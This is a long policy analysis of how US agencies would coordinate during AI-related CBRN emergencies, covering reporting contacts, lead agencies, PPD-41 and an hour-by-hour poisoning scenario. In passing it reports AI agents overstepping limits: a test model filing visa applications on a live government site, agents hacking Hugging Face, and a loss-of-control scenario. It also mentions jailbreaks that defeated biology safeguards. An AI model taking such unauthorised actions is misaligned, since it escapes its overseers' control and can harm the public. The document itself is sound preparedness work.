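*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with an AI emergency. It adapts scenario analysis into five steps: naming a threat, writing a plausible story about it, listing how the government could detect it, listing how the government could prevent or respond to it, and looking for gaps. The three threats it covers are an AI system escaping its developer's control, a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and people using a publicly released model to develop biological weapons.

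The method looks for gaps in detection, response and overall preparedness. The gap most relevant to a contact point is in escalation, which means getting a warning from the person who has it to the person who can act on it. In the loss-of-control story, some of the company's employees are worried enough to become whistleblowers, but they don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously.

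Wasil and colleagues recommend at least one hotline with staff trained to recognise AI-related national security emergencies. They also recommend an AI emergency preparedness unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. The hotline would receive warnings and do the initial triage, and the unit could do much of the routing. Regular drills would test whether the arrangement works, and regular interviews with researchers at the leading developers, perhaps monthly, would pick up warnings that nobody had thought to phone in. A fictional scenario can show that a step is missing, but not how often warnings would go astray. OpenAI's email to Australia suggests that the step is missing in practice too.

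Developers also need information from the government. They have to guess what questions someone working on a weapons programme would ask, because the officials who know can't share classified information with them. Two proposals from 2026 aim to get developers and the government to share information with each other.

The first, *After Mythos*, is a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, the federal "fusion point" for information on AI risk. ODNI would gather classified intelligence, and CAISI would contribute what companies and outside evaluators report. ODNI would then send warnings, at suitable levels of classification, to the chief AI officers of federal agencies and to industry. It would also develop a set of warning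 signs tied to agreed responses, like the triggers Panjabi wants. When an incident crossed a defined severity threshold, a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT) would convene outside experts the government had already vetted.

This design suits cyber defence best, because a warning about a software flaw lets somebody patch it. It is less suited to a report about a person. ODNI has no agents who can go and question that person, and an intelligence office that received Americans' private conversations would face strong civil liberties objections. The plan also relies on CAISI to deal with the companies. Rosen and Covino want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times what it gets now.

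The second proposal, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), puts CBRN threats first. Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering CBRN weapons. The proposal starts from a dispute between the US government and Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the government forced the company to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak, and users regained access only after an agreement on 30 June. Hersman calls this a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went.

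Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a standing body that government and companies would govern together. Companies would share suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about what models can do, and evidence that foreign actors were targeting or misusing the models, but not logs that identify users. In return, they would get classified intelligence to help them design safeguards. The centre would also run classified tests of models and pass on warnings in a crisis.

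Most of the difficulty is practical. Granting security clearances to company staff is slow, and only US citizens are eligible, which excludes many AI researchers. Hersman therefore proposes a small core of cleared experts, with others given one-time access to a particular secret when they need it. "Tear line" reports would provide a less classified version of the same intelligence for wider distribution. Firewalls would stop regulators and police from using the shared data to punish anyone, and the centre would not enforce domestic law or collect foreign intelligence.

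*Safe harbours* are legal protections that would reduce companies' liability for sharing information in good faith. They matter more for CBRN than they might for other subjects, because export-control law can make it an offence to pass on weapons-related findings. A developer that discovers something alarming about its own model may therefore be legally safer keeping quiet. Hersman takes the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a precedent, but that act was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

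Two-way sharing already works on a small scale for nuclear weapons. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, to develop a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from ordinary ones about reactors, medicine or history. NNSA specialists first tested how Claude handled nuclear questions. They then gave Anthropic indicators that help to tell the two kinds of conversation apart, and Anthropic used these to build the classifier. In August 2025 the company announced that the classifier had sorted test conversations with about 96% accuracy and was running on real traffic.

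This avoided the secrecy problem, since the NNSA didn't have to share weapon designs and Anthropic didn't have to share its users' conversations. It would be harder to repeat for biology, because the NNSA and its laboratories hold most of what the US government knows about building nuclear weapons, whereas knowledge of pathogens is spread across universities, companies and several departments. An accuracy of 96% could also mean many false alarms or almost none, depending on how many of the errors are false positives. Someone at Anthropic also still has to decide whom to contact when the classifier finds something.

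### The reporting protocol promised in October 2026

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has promised to build a reporting channel. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October 2026, it assigned the work to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces the assignment to an Anthropic test model that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael's system should give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues". If jailbreaks stay on that list, the system could cover Case 2, where the broken safeguard concerns biology.

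By early December the government had not published a protocol. CNA reported that Michael told the task force on 12 November that there had been progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, but the meeting was mainly about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. On 3 December officials met companies that had signed the White House accord. The commitments listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover audits, board reviews and internal controls, but not a reporting protocol. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, has called incident reporting a central priority and says mandatory reporting is under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's 120 days end in February 2027.

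The day after Michael got the job, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) excludes from that definition anything that an "adversarial source" told the agent to do. A user who talks a model into helping with a toxin has instructed it, so neither Case 1 nor Case 2 would count as a control incident.

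The guidance doesn't create a single contact either. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a developer first makes any report the law requires, including to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the police. It may then volunteer further details to both CAISI and the National Security Agency's AI centre.

Michael's assignment therefore formally extends beyond cyber incidents, but the published work is about hacking and runaway agents. Stan says the task force will commission a risk report from the President's science advisers, with biosecurity as one of its three subjects. Nothing public so far indicates that the protocol will cover a suspicious user.

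| Arrangement | Main purpose | Could it pass a suspect's name to the police? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI coordinators | Threats involving weapons of mass destruction, including suspicious DNA orders | Yes, they are the police | Working |
| Hotline and preparedness unit (Wasil and colleagues) | AI-related national security emergencies | Probably, if its rules allowed | Proposed |
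| ODNI fusion point (Rosen and Covino) | Combining intelligence with reports from industry | Only through another agency | Proposed |
| AI Threat Fusion Center (Hersman) | Classified sharing, with CBRN first | No, companies would withhold identities | Proposed |
| Michael's protocol | Early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Unknown | In preparation |

### The argument for one contact

The case for a single contact rests on five premises:

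1. In some CBRN cases, a developer is the first or only holder of a fact that could stop an attack or help its victims.
2. The fact does little good until it reaches somebody with the power to act on it.
3. The developer often can't tell who that is.
4. A standing office with specialists and an up-to-date list of contacts can tell, and can do so faster.
5. The office doesn't add delays or failures that outweigh this gain.

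The first premise is hard to dispute after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, even though that attack did not involve chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The second premise holds for reports about people but less well for reports about models. In Case 2, most of the response is repairing the safeguard, which the developer can do itself.

Some AI companies know better than others whom to contact in government. OpenAI and Anthropic have both helped police in cases of threatened violence, so they evidently have some contacts. But those cases involved familiar crimes. A report of a suspected toxin might need to go to a poisons laboratory, or to an agency whose interest in the user is classified. A start-up with thirty employees, or a foreign laboratory whose open-weight model was found in an American flat, would probably have no contacts at all.

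Arithmetic partly supports the fourth premise. Suppose that ten developers each need to be able to reach twelve agencies. Without a central office, they have 10 × 12 = 120 pairs of contacts to keep current, and some of these go out of date whenever somebody changes jobs. With a central office, there are only 10 + 12 = 22. This makes contacts easier to maintain, but it doesn't ensure that the office will judge reports well. Without specialists, it would either forward everything or hold back reports that it didn't understand.

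Most of the serious objections are to the fifth premise.

### Failure, delay and fear of self-incrimination

If every report passes through one office, a power cut, a cyberattack or a tired duty officer could stop them all. Developers can still have a single number to call, with a second desk in another city taking over any report that the first has not acknowledged within, say, fifteen minutes. If each desk independently missed 2% of reports, the two together would miss only one in 2,500. Real desks would do worse, because they would share training, software and perhaps the same mistaken idea of which questions are dangerous.

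An office can also weaken over time. CAISI lost a newly hired director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reported. An informal contact that depends on one well-connected official would not survive such turnover. Congress could make the office harder to neglect by establishing it in law with its own budget.

Delay is a serious objection for some hazards and a minor one for others. During a chemical release, a developer with useful information should call the local emergency number first and the contact afterwards, so the contact should never be the only permitted route. In Case 1, the user has been asking questions for three weeks, so an extra hour matters much less than reaching the right specialist. The contact can also reduce delay by sending a report to several agencies at once.

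Companies have better grounds to fear self-incrimination. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although it is unclear whether the law required a report. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. In the United States, Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and the task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Their complaint about lateness was fair, since the applications ran from May to August and the public heard about them only in October. Still, these two cases might well lead a company lawyer to advise saying as little as possible.

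The FBI's position makes this worse, because a developer that called an FBI coordinator about a dangerous user would be giving information to the Justice Department, which might later investigate the developer. The department now has its own AI task force, which includes the FBI. The task force's duties include coordinating criminal and civil enforcement and acting as the department's main contact with the White House task force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

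In November the White House task force urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents over the next 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, instead describes the beneficiaries as companies whose defences AI-driven attacks have overwhelmed. On either account the relief is for cyber incidents, so a developer that reports a broken biology safeguard gets no benefit from it. The task force's request to agencies also would not stop a victim's family from suing.

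Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to avoid a penalty for an inadvertent mistake by reporting it to a system run by NASA, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI would stop regulators from using a report against a company that made it promptly, but they could still act on the underlying conduct if they learned of it another way. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then escape the consequences of its own negligence just by reporting it first.

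### A firewall that still allows an arrest

Hersman's firewall protects companies from punishment for what they share, and it protects users by keeping their conversations from reaching the police through an intelligence body. Both protections seem worth having. But if the user in Case 1 really is making a toxin, somebody has to arrest them, and the AI Threat Fusion Center would not have the user's name or any role in law enforcement. The essay does not explain how the police would get the name.

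Separate channels would remove most of the conflict. Test results, jailbreaks and anonymised patterns of questioning would go to the fusion centre, behind the firewall. A report about a particular person would go to the single contact and from there to the FBI, under a published threshold. If analysts at the fusion centre saw a pattern that suggested a danger to life, they would ask the developer to look at the account again and consider making its own report through the contact, rather than send their own file to the police.

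This would also help prosecutors, who could present the developer's records in court without revealing classified intelligence. The drawback is that analysts under pressure after an attack would probably use the exception far more often, asking developers to take another look until the firewall had very little effect. Publishing the number of such requests each year would at least let outsiders see if this was happening.

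The legal protections should also differ for developers and users. A developer that reports promptly needs some assurance that the report won't be used against it, but this is no reason to protect the user from prosecution.

### Case 1 with a contact in place

Suppose a reviewer at the developer in Case 1 becomes worried about a user's conversations, and the developer has a contact to call. The duty officer takes the call, then rings back to confirm the caller's identity. An on-call toxin specialist reads extracts from the conversations with the user's name removed. If the questions look like ordinary drug research, the matter ends there and the government never learns who the user is.

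Suppose instead that the specialist is worried too. The office asks for the account details and sends them to the FBI coordinator for the area where the payment card is registered. It also asks the FBI whether any DNA supplier has reported a similar order. By the evening, the office tells the developer how to handle the account. It might ask the developer to leave the account open until noon the next day, with the model giving only general replies. The office has to word that request carefully, because if it asked the developer to keep searching the user's conversations, an American court might decide that the company was acting for the government and that the search needed a warrant.

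The payment card on the suspended account may belong to a pharmacology student whose supervisor can explain the activity by phone. The office then tells the developer, which restores the account and learns that its filter flagged legitimate work. If the card is stolen and the address false, the FBI has a lead but no suspect. A search for DNA orders may also find nothing, since people can extract some toxins from plants, and someone working at home could buy DNA from a supplier outside the federal scheme.

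A single point of contact depends on the developer deciding to call. In the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI chose not to, so the lack of a phone number wasn't the problem. A contact might still help developers make that decision if it accepted questions as well as reports. A reviewer who was unsure could describe the conversations to a specialist without naming anyone and ask how worrying they were, before the company decided whether to make a report that could send police to someone's home.

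## Lead agencies in existing emergency plans

When a contact office passes a report to several agencies, each may wait for another to take charge. Emergency plans try to prevent this by naming a *lead agency* for a response or a defined part of one. The United States has such plans for terrorism, disease, radiation, chemical spills and cyberattacks. None of them gives an AI developer a role, and Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the government's National Preparedness Report left out AI risks. Officials would still start with the existing plans, because these apply to a chemical attack whether or not AI was used to prepare it.

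### Directing, coordinating and answering for the result

The word "lead" covers three roles. An agency directs if it can give orders other agencies must obey. It coordinates if it calls meetings, circulates information and gets the others to agree on a plan, while each keeps control of its own staff. It is answerable if the President and Congress expect its head to explain what went wrong.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), publishes several of the plans. FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) defines command as "directing or ordering by virtue of explicit statutory, regulatory, or delegated authority". It defines coordination as a systematic exchange of analysis and information among the officials concerned.

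Most federal lead agencies can only coordinate. In an outbreak, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the federal health response, but it can't order a city to close a restaurant or the FBI to hand over evidence. The Secretary of Homeland Security may be accountable for an entire federal response while directing very few of the people in it.

A demand for "one agency in charge" of AI emergencies could therefore mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. The President could quickly name a coordinator, but giving one agency power to direct the other departments would usually take an act of Congress, because the laws on searching a house, quarantining a patient or seizing a radioactive source give those powers to particular officials. Many of those officials work for states and cities, which no federal department commands.

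### One commander or several

The Incident Command System is the standard American method for managing an emergency response. It grew out of the California wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies arrived with different radios, job titles and chains of command. One incident commander sets the objectives, and section chiefs run operations, planning, logistics and finance. Every responder has one supervisor, and a supervisor normally oversees three to seven people, so the same structure can work for the crew of one fire engine or for several thousand people.

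Under *unity of command*, one person gives orders to everyone involved in a response. This works well for a house fire, where the fire chief has authority over nearly everything that matters. It works much less well for a mass poisoning, because detectives can search and arrest, health officers can close premises and order tests, and neither group can lend its legal powers to the other.

For these cases the system has a variant called *unified command*. A senior official from each organisation with legal authority joins a small group at the scene, which agrees on one set of objectives and one action plan. Each official still commands only their own people. Working to one plan under separate chains of command is called *unity of effort*. Further from the scene, the federal government can form a Unified Coordination Group, in which departments arrange support for the local command without replacing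 it.

Unity of effort lasts only as long as the members agree. Suppose detectives want to keep the name of a suspected poison secret, so that an accomplice doesn't destroy the rest of it, while doctors want every hospital in the state to know. A single commander could settle this quickly, but a unified command has to talk it through and, if that fails, pass the question up to people who know less about both the investigation and the patients. The delay is a disadvantage, but a police commander with power over the doctors would probably make worse medical decisions, and no federal official could lawfully take command of a city health department and a private AI company just because they hold useful information. An AI-related response would therefore almost certainly have to rely on unity of effort.

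### Terrorism and the two federal leads

The division of responsibility between investigators and rescuers is older than DHS. An earlier federal plan for terrorism put the FBI in charge of crisis management and FEMA in charge of consequence management.

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush tried to join the two. Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5, issued in 2003, told the government to treat crisis and consequence management as a single function and made the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incidents. The Secretary takes on that job if any one of four things happens:

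- another federal agency asks for the Secretary's help
- state and local authorities are overwhelmed and ask for federal help
- more than one federal agency becomes substantially involved
- the President tells the Secretary to take over

The Attorney General nevertheless kept the lead on criminal investigations of terrorism, as the National Response Plan's *Terrorism Incident Law Enforcement and Investigation Annex* (2004) stated. That plan is obsolete, but FEMA's 2023 annexes still list the directive among their authorities, and federal statute separately gives the Attorney General primary responsibility for investigating terrorism. Crisis management and consequence management never fully became a single function, and the annexes still assign the first to the FBI and the second to others.

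Under the nuclear annex, any information about a possible weapon of mass destruction goes immediately to the FBI, which starts a *threat credibility evaluation*. Specialists at FBI headquarters and the local coordinator, the same person DNA suppliers call, confer with other agencies about whether the threat is real, whether it could kill many people and what to do first. If investigators suspect an actual device, they assume that it works and that its owner means to use it.

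When a threat is credible, the FBI opens a Joint Operations Center near the scene and a Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategic Group at headquarters. FEMA runs a unit inside the Strategic Group that passes information between the investigators and the people looking after victims. The Joint Operations Center has a command group of senior officials, which can include private partners when needed. This is probably the easiest way for an AI developer to take part in coordinating the response under the present plans, though it depends on the FBI inviting one.

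FEMA's influence grows if the President, usually at a governor's request, declares an emergency or major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law. FEMA can then give other agencies "mission assignments" and pay for the work. Many CBRN incidents would make too few people ill to overwhelm a state, so they would never lead to a declaration.

### Disease and toxins

Under FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the local health department normally leads in its own area. HHS leads when the area needs federal medical help, and the FBI leads the law enforcement response if anyone suspects the incident was intentional. If the President makes a Stafford Act declaration, FEMA shares the lead with HHS.

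An assistant secretary at HHS judges when other departments need to join the response, based on signs such as a very rare disease, the same illness appearing in separate places at once, or a criminal investigation that needs medical support. According to the annex, an incident that requires coordination between two or more federal departments also leads to a task force under a White House coordinator. The coordination group may meet at HHS, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or FEMA's national centre, or near the outbreak. This flexibility is useful to officials, but an AI developer with an urgent document would have several possible places to send it and no obvious way to choose between them.

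The annex replaced versions from 2008 and 2017 and appears to still be current. FEMA's *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025) extends it to poisons that living things make. That puts ricin under the annex, but it doesn't help in the first hours, when doctors may be unable to tell a natural toxin from an industrial chemical. Several agencies also stay involved after the diagnosis. For example, FEMA planning guidance makes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responsible for cleaning up land and public infrastructure after a biological attack.

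### Radiation and nuclear weapons

For radioactive material, the lead agency depends on where the material came from and whether anyone released it on purpose. The Defense and Energy Departments each lead for weapons and facilities in their own custody. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leads for the power stations and commercial materials it licenses. If a member of the public finds a lost or abandoned source, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, the NNSA, leads. For any intentional incident, FEMA leads the response while the FBI investigates.

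The lead agency can therefore change even when the hazard stays the same. If a lorry carrying a licensed source crashes and the source breaks open, the NRC leads. If detectives then find that someone rammed the lorry to get at the source, FEMA takes over as lead for the response. The annex allows more than one lead agency in the same incident and refers disagreements to the national coordinating bodies.

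It also gives private companies specific duties. The operator of a nuclear site, which is usually the first to know that something has gone wrong, must control the hazard on its site, tell the state and local governments, and advise them on protecting people nearby. Companies with an NRC licence must by law notify both the commission and those governments. An AI developer is in a somewhat similar position, since it may be the first to know and it controls the system involved, but it has no licence, no regulator with a duty officer, and no rule about when to call.

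### Chemical spills and the on-scene coordinator

The National Contingency Plan, a federal regulation dating from 1968, covers oil spills and releases of hazardous substances. Of the existing plans, it comes closest to giving a federal official real command. A *federal on-scene coordinator*, chosen in advance for each area, can direct the work at the scene as well as coordinate it. The EPA normally provides the coordinator inland and the Coast Guard does so on the coast, but the Defense and Energy departments provide their own for releases from their facilities.

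A company that spills more than a set quantity must immediately call the National Response Center, a 24-hour line run by the Coast Guard. AI developers have no such single point of contact. The company generally pays for the clean-up and often carries it out, but the coordinator can take over if the company does it badly. In a large oil spill, a company representative may join federal and state officials in the unified command.

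Giving the polluter a seat helps officials work faster, because the company knows the pipework and owns much of the equipment. The same applies to an AI developer whose safeguards have failed. The developer may deserve blame, but it may also be the only organisation able to explain what information a suspect got from the model. The spill rules make the company pay whether or not it was careless, which leaves less to argue about on the first day, but no comparable rule exists for AI developers.

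The plan covers releases into the environment, so it may not apply to a deliberate poisoning through food. The EPA also leads the plan's wider federal counterpart, a support function for oil and hazardous materials that involves thirteen other agencies, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). That review judged US strategies for responding to chemical terrorism at least adequate, but found the hierarchy of plans so complex that responders might struggle to put it into practice. It also noted that several software tools linking federal and local CBRN responders had been discontinued.

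Much of the system's strength comes from dealing with accidents. One database that the committee used lists about 30 acts of chemical terrorism in the United States between 1970 and 2020, while some 800,000 hazardous shipments move around the country every day. Crews get plenty of practice, but mostly with substances named on a shipping document or a factory's inventory. In an attack with an unknown chemical, they have to work from symptoms, and the committee warned that they might mistake nerve-agent poisoning for an ordinary medical emergency. An AI developer's record of what a suspect asked about could help identify the chemical, but none of the plans provides for anyone to look for it.

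Local planners already expect some emergencies to move from one plan to another. The *Maryland-National Capital Region Area Contingency Plan* (2021) was written mainly for spills, but one of its annexes recognises HHS as the primary agency for a biological attack.

### The cyber plan, Presidential Policy Directive 41

Only the plan for cyberattacks is designed around a private company that is the scene of the incident, a source of evidence and the owner of the systems that need repair. President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), on the federal response to cyber incidents, in July 2016. According to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*, Lisa Monaco, then the President's homeland security adviser, hoped it would answer a question companies asked too often: "who do I call for help?"

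The directive, which the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) gives in full, divides the federal work into three lines that run at the same time:

- *Threat response* means finding and stopping the attacker. Investigators collect evidence at the company, work out who was behind the attack, link related incidents and look for other victims. The Justice Department leads, through the FBI and a joint task force on cyber investigations.
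- *Asset response* means helping the company to protect its systems and repair the weakness, and warning others that have the same weakness. DHS leads, through a centre that now belongs to its cybersecurity agency, CISA.
- *Intelligence support* means building a picture of the wider threat: analysing trends, identifying what the government still doesn't know and helping to weaken adversaries' capabilities. ODNI leads.

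Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-41* reproduces an explanation in which officials compared a cyberattack to arson and the asset responders to firefighters. The threat responders would then be the detectives. Both groups need to enter the building, and they can work at the same time.

The company's own tasks include keeping the business running and dealing with customers, lawyers and the press. The government normally stays out of these tasks but keeps itself informed. Federal responders must protect the company's sensitive information as far as the law permits, and they generally let the company decide when to notify the public and other firms. They may also send staff to work on site at the company during the incident.

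Ordinary cooperation is enough for most cyberattacks. A *significant* incident, meaning one likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health, can lead to the formation of a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The White House's national security committees can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing interagency body. Two or more of the Cyber Response Group's member agencies can also request one. An attack on infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic requires one automatically.

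The three lead agencies normally form the core of the group, which can add companies, states and foreign governments. The group coordinates its members' work, but each agency keeps operational control of its own people. Disputes go to the Cyber Response Group and then, if necessary, to the White House committees. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) adds two rules that would be useful elsewhere. If a cyberattack also causes physical harm, the cyber group must combine with whichever group is managing that harm. After a group disbands, its performance must be reviewed within 30 days.

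This arrangement fits an AI case quite well. The FBI would look for the user and anyone behind them. A technical agency would help the developer repair its safeguards and find out whether other models had the same weakness. ODNI would assess whether the case was part of a wider pattern, such as foreign groups seeking the same kind of help. Under the rule on physical harm, HHS or the EPA would help the victims. Because agencies are assigned by task rather than by hazard, all of this could begin before a laboratory had determined whether the substance was biological or chemical.

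Unlike a hacked company, which is usually a victim, an AI developer may have supplied the help and may face lawsuits over it. Letting the developer decide whom to notify would be risky in Case 2, where a jailbreak that defeats one company's biology safeguards might also work on a competitor's. The developer's interests diverge from the public's more sharply than a company's do in most cyberattacks, so an AI version of the plan would need to defer less to the developer.

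PPD-41 also wouldn't clearly apply as it stands. It defines a cyber incident as an event that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers or the information on them. None of these is lost when a chatbot answers a dangerous question. The definition can include a weakness in security procedures or internal controls that an attacker could exploit, so a lawyer might argue that it covers the jailbreak in Case 2. That argument would be much harder to make for Case 3, in which people are in hospital and the developer's computers are working normally.

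In 2025, ODNI also broke up the centre that was supposed to lead intelligence support under the directive, along with its centre for counterproliferation and biosecurity. An ODNI fact sheet described this as integrating their core functions into other units, while ABC News' *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* described it as dissolving the centres. The functions formally remain, but a company using an old contact list would not reach anyone.

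The administration planned to review PPD-41 alongside its 2026 cyber strategy, according to PYMNTS, but no replacement appears to have been published. The White House announced on 25 November 2026 that it would move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. It gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

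Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is standing in as National Cyber Director after the President removed Sean Cairncross, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). For now, one person heads the agency responsible for intelligence support, the White House cyber office and the AI task force. That may speed up decisions, but the arrangement is temporary and depends on one official, and the Senate will consider a permanent cyber director.

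### The plans compared

| Hazard | Lead | Coordinating body | Trigger | Role of the private firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism of any kind | FBI, for the investigation | Joint Operations Center locally; for weapons of mass destruction, the Strategic Group nationally | A suspected federal crime or credible threat | The FBI may invite it into the command group |
| Disease or natural toxin | Local health department; HHS for federal medical help | Unified Coordination Group, at one of several sites | HHS's judgement, or a presidential declaration | Consulted as needed |
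| Chemical or oil release | EPA inland, Coast Guard on the coast | Unified command with a federal on-scene coordinator | An actual or threatened release into the environment | Must report the spill and generally pay; often cleans up and may join the command |
| Radiological accident | The agency that owns, licenses or regulates the material, with the EPA or Coast Guard for most of the rest | Unified command, with more federal support if needed | Usually a report from the operator or carrier | Controls the hazard on its site and advises local government |
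| Radiological or nuclear attack | FEMA for the response, FBI for the investigation | Unified Coordination Group, linked to the FBI's Strategic Group | Known or suspected intent | As for an accident, if a licensed site is involved |
| Significant cyber incident | FBI, DHS and ODNI, each for one line of work | Cyber Unified Coordination Group | Likely demonstrable harm to national interests or public safety | Runs its own recovery and may join the group |

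Firms that handle dangerous materials have the clearest duties. An AI developer handles only information, so under most existing emergency plans it would count as a witness or an outside expert, and responders might not think to involve it at all.

### Case 3, hour by hour

In Case 3, eleven patients in three hospitals have an unexplained illness, and the AI conversations on a suspect's phone have been deleted. The times and extra details below are invented. Times are measured from when someone first connects the patients.

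At hour 0, a poison control centre realises that doctors at all three hospitals have asked it about the same symptoms. The city health department takes the lead, in line with the biological annex, and the state laboratory begins testing. Nobody knows whether the cause is an infection, a toxin or a chemical.

At hour 3, the health department calls the CDC and the local FBI office. The FBI starts a threat credibility evaluation and leads the investigation, while HHS prepares to lead any federal medical help. The two federal leads have different jobs and don't conflict.

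At hour 6, a patient mentions a former colleague who made threats. Police search the man's home and find the phone and an unlabelled powder. The plans assign different lead agencies depending on what the powder is, which police can't tell by looking at it. If it is an industrial chemical that could escape from the house, the National Contingency Plan puts an EPA coordinator in charge of dealing with it. If it is a natural toxin, the biological annex and its addendum apply, and HHS leads the federal health response.

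In the meantime, the FBI controls the house as a crime scene, so the evidence is probably safe. The labels are also confusing, because the nuclear annex uses "OSC" for both the FBI's official at a scene and the federal on-scene coordinator. Responders who hear over the radio that "the OSC wants the samples" could send the samples to the wrong laboratory.

At hour 7, a detective opens the AI app and finds the conversation history empty. No plan mentions the AI developer, so the detective doesn't know whom to call, and no one else is assigned to contact the company. The city police might ask for the records as evidence while the health department separately asks for any clue to the poison. The developer would then have to check two urgent requests from strangers. Or each agency might assume the other has already asked.

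At hour 12, HHS asks other departments to join a coordination group. The plans then conflict again, this time over who manages the whole federal response. HHS leads under the biological annex, possibly with a White House coordinator above it. But the 2003 directive lets the Secretary of Homeland Security take over management when several federal agencies are substantially involved, as they now are. With eleven patients and no disaster declaration, the White House would probably leave HHS in charge. The conflict might do no harm until the departments disagreed about, say, whether to announce that a poisoner might have accomplices.

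At hour 16, the developer's night staff find copies of the conversations and send them to the FBI. The suspect had asked repeatedly about one toxin. Prosecutors will want the full record and proof of where it came from, but the doctors need only the toxin's name, and need it immediately. If the FBI has opened a Strategic Group, the name should reach them through FEMA's unit in that group. Otherwise, an agent has to remember to call the hospital. The suspect may have been writing a novel, so the laboratory should use the name to choose which test to run first, not as a substitute for testing.

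At Hour 20, the test comes back positive. The biological annex now clearly applies, which settles the question from Hour 6, and doctors change the treatment. The EPA is still involved because somebody has to make the house safe.

At hour 24, the developer discovers that the suspect used a jailbreak and that four other accounts have tried the same wording. Again, no plan covers the developer's part in the response. The FBI can investigate the four users. The developer fixes its model overnight, but nobody is responsible for checking that the fix works or for warning other developers, as the asset-response lead would be in a cyberattack. The developer decides for itself whether to tell its competitors.

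The most damaging delay in this timeline is the ten hours between finding the phone and learning the toxin's name. The developer needs some of that time to search its records and confirm that the request is genuine, but much of the rest could be avoided without a new agency or law. The FBI's credibility evaluation already brings the right people together at Hour 3, and its checklist could include two more questions: whether the suspect used an AI model, and which named person is calling the developer.

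## Who would lead when an AI system is involved

Adding two questions to the FBI's checklist would help in Case 3, where people are already ill and the FBI is already involved, but not in Case 2, where a biology safeguard has failed and no suspect, patient or spill has triggered an existing plan. Between June and October 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order on frontier models, signed an accord with AI companies and set up a task force, but none of these names a lead agency for a CBRN emergency. The closest step so far is a study of biosecurity risk that the task force commissioned in October.

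### The June executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with cyberattacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA, and relies on a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

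Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any reading that would require a licence or permit for new models. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn clients of the law firm Skadden in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may do worse when they seek government contracts.

For CBRN purposes, the order's main weakness is its test, which would not cover a model with an expert's grasp of virology but a mediocre ability to hack. The most capable models tend to be good at both, so the NSA will probably see most of the models that matter for CBRN, but the order gives it no reason to examine their biological capabilities. The order assigns no tasks to HHS, the FBI or the Energy Department. A general clause also preserves each department's existing legal authority, so the division of work for terrorism, disease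 and radiation does not change.

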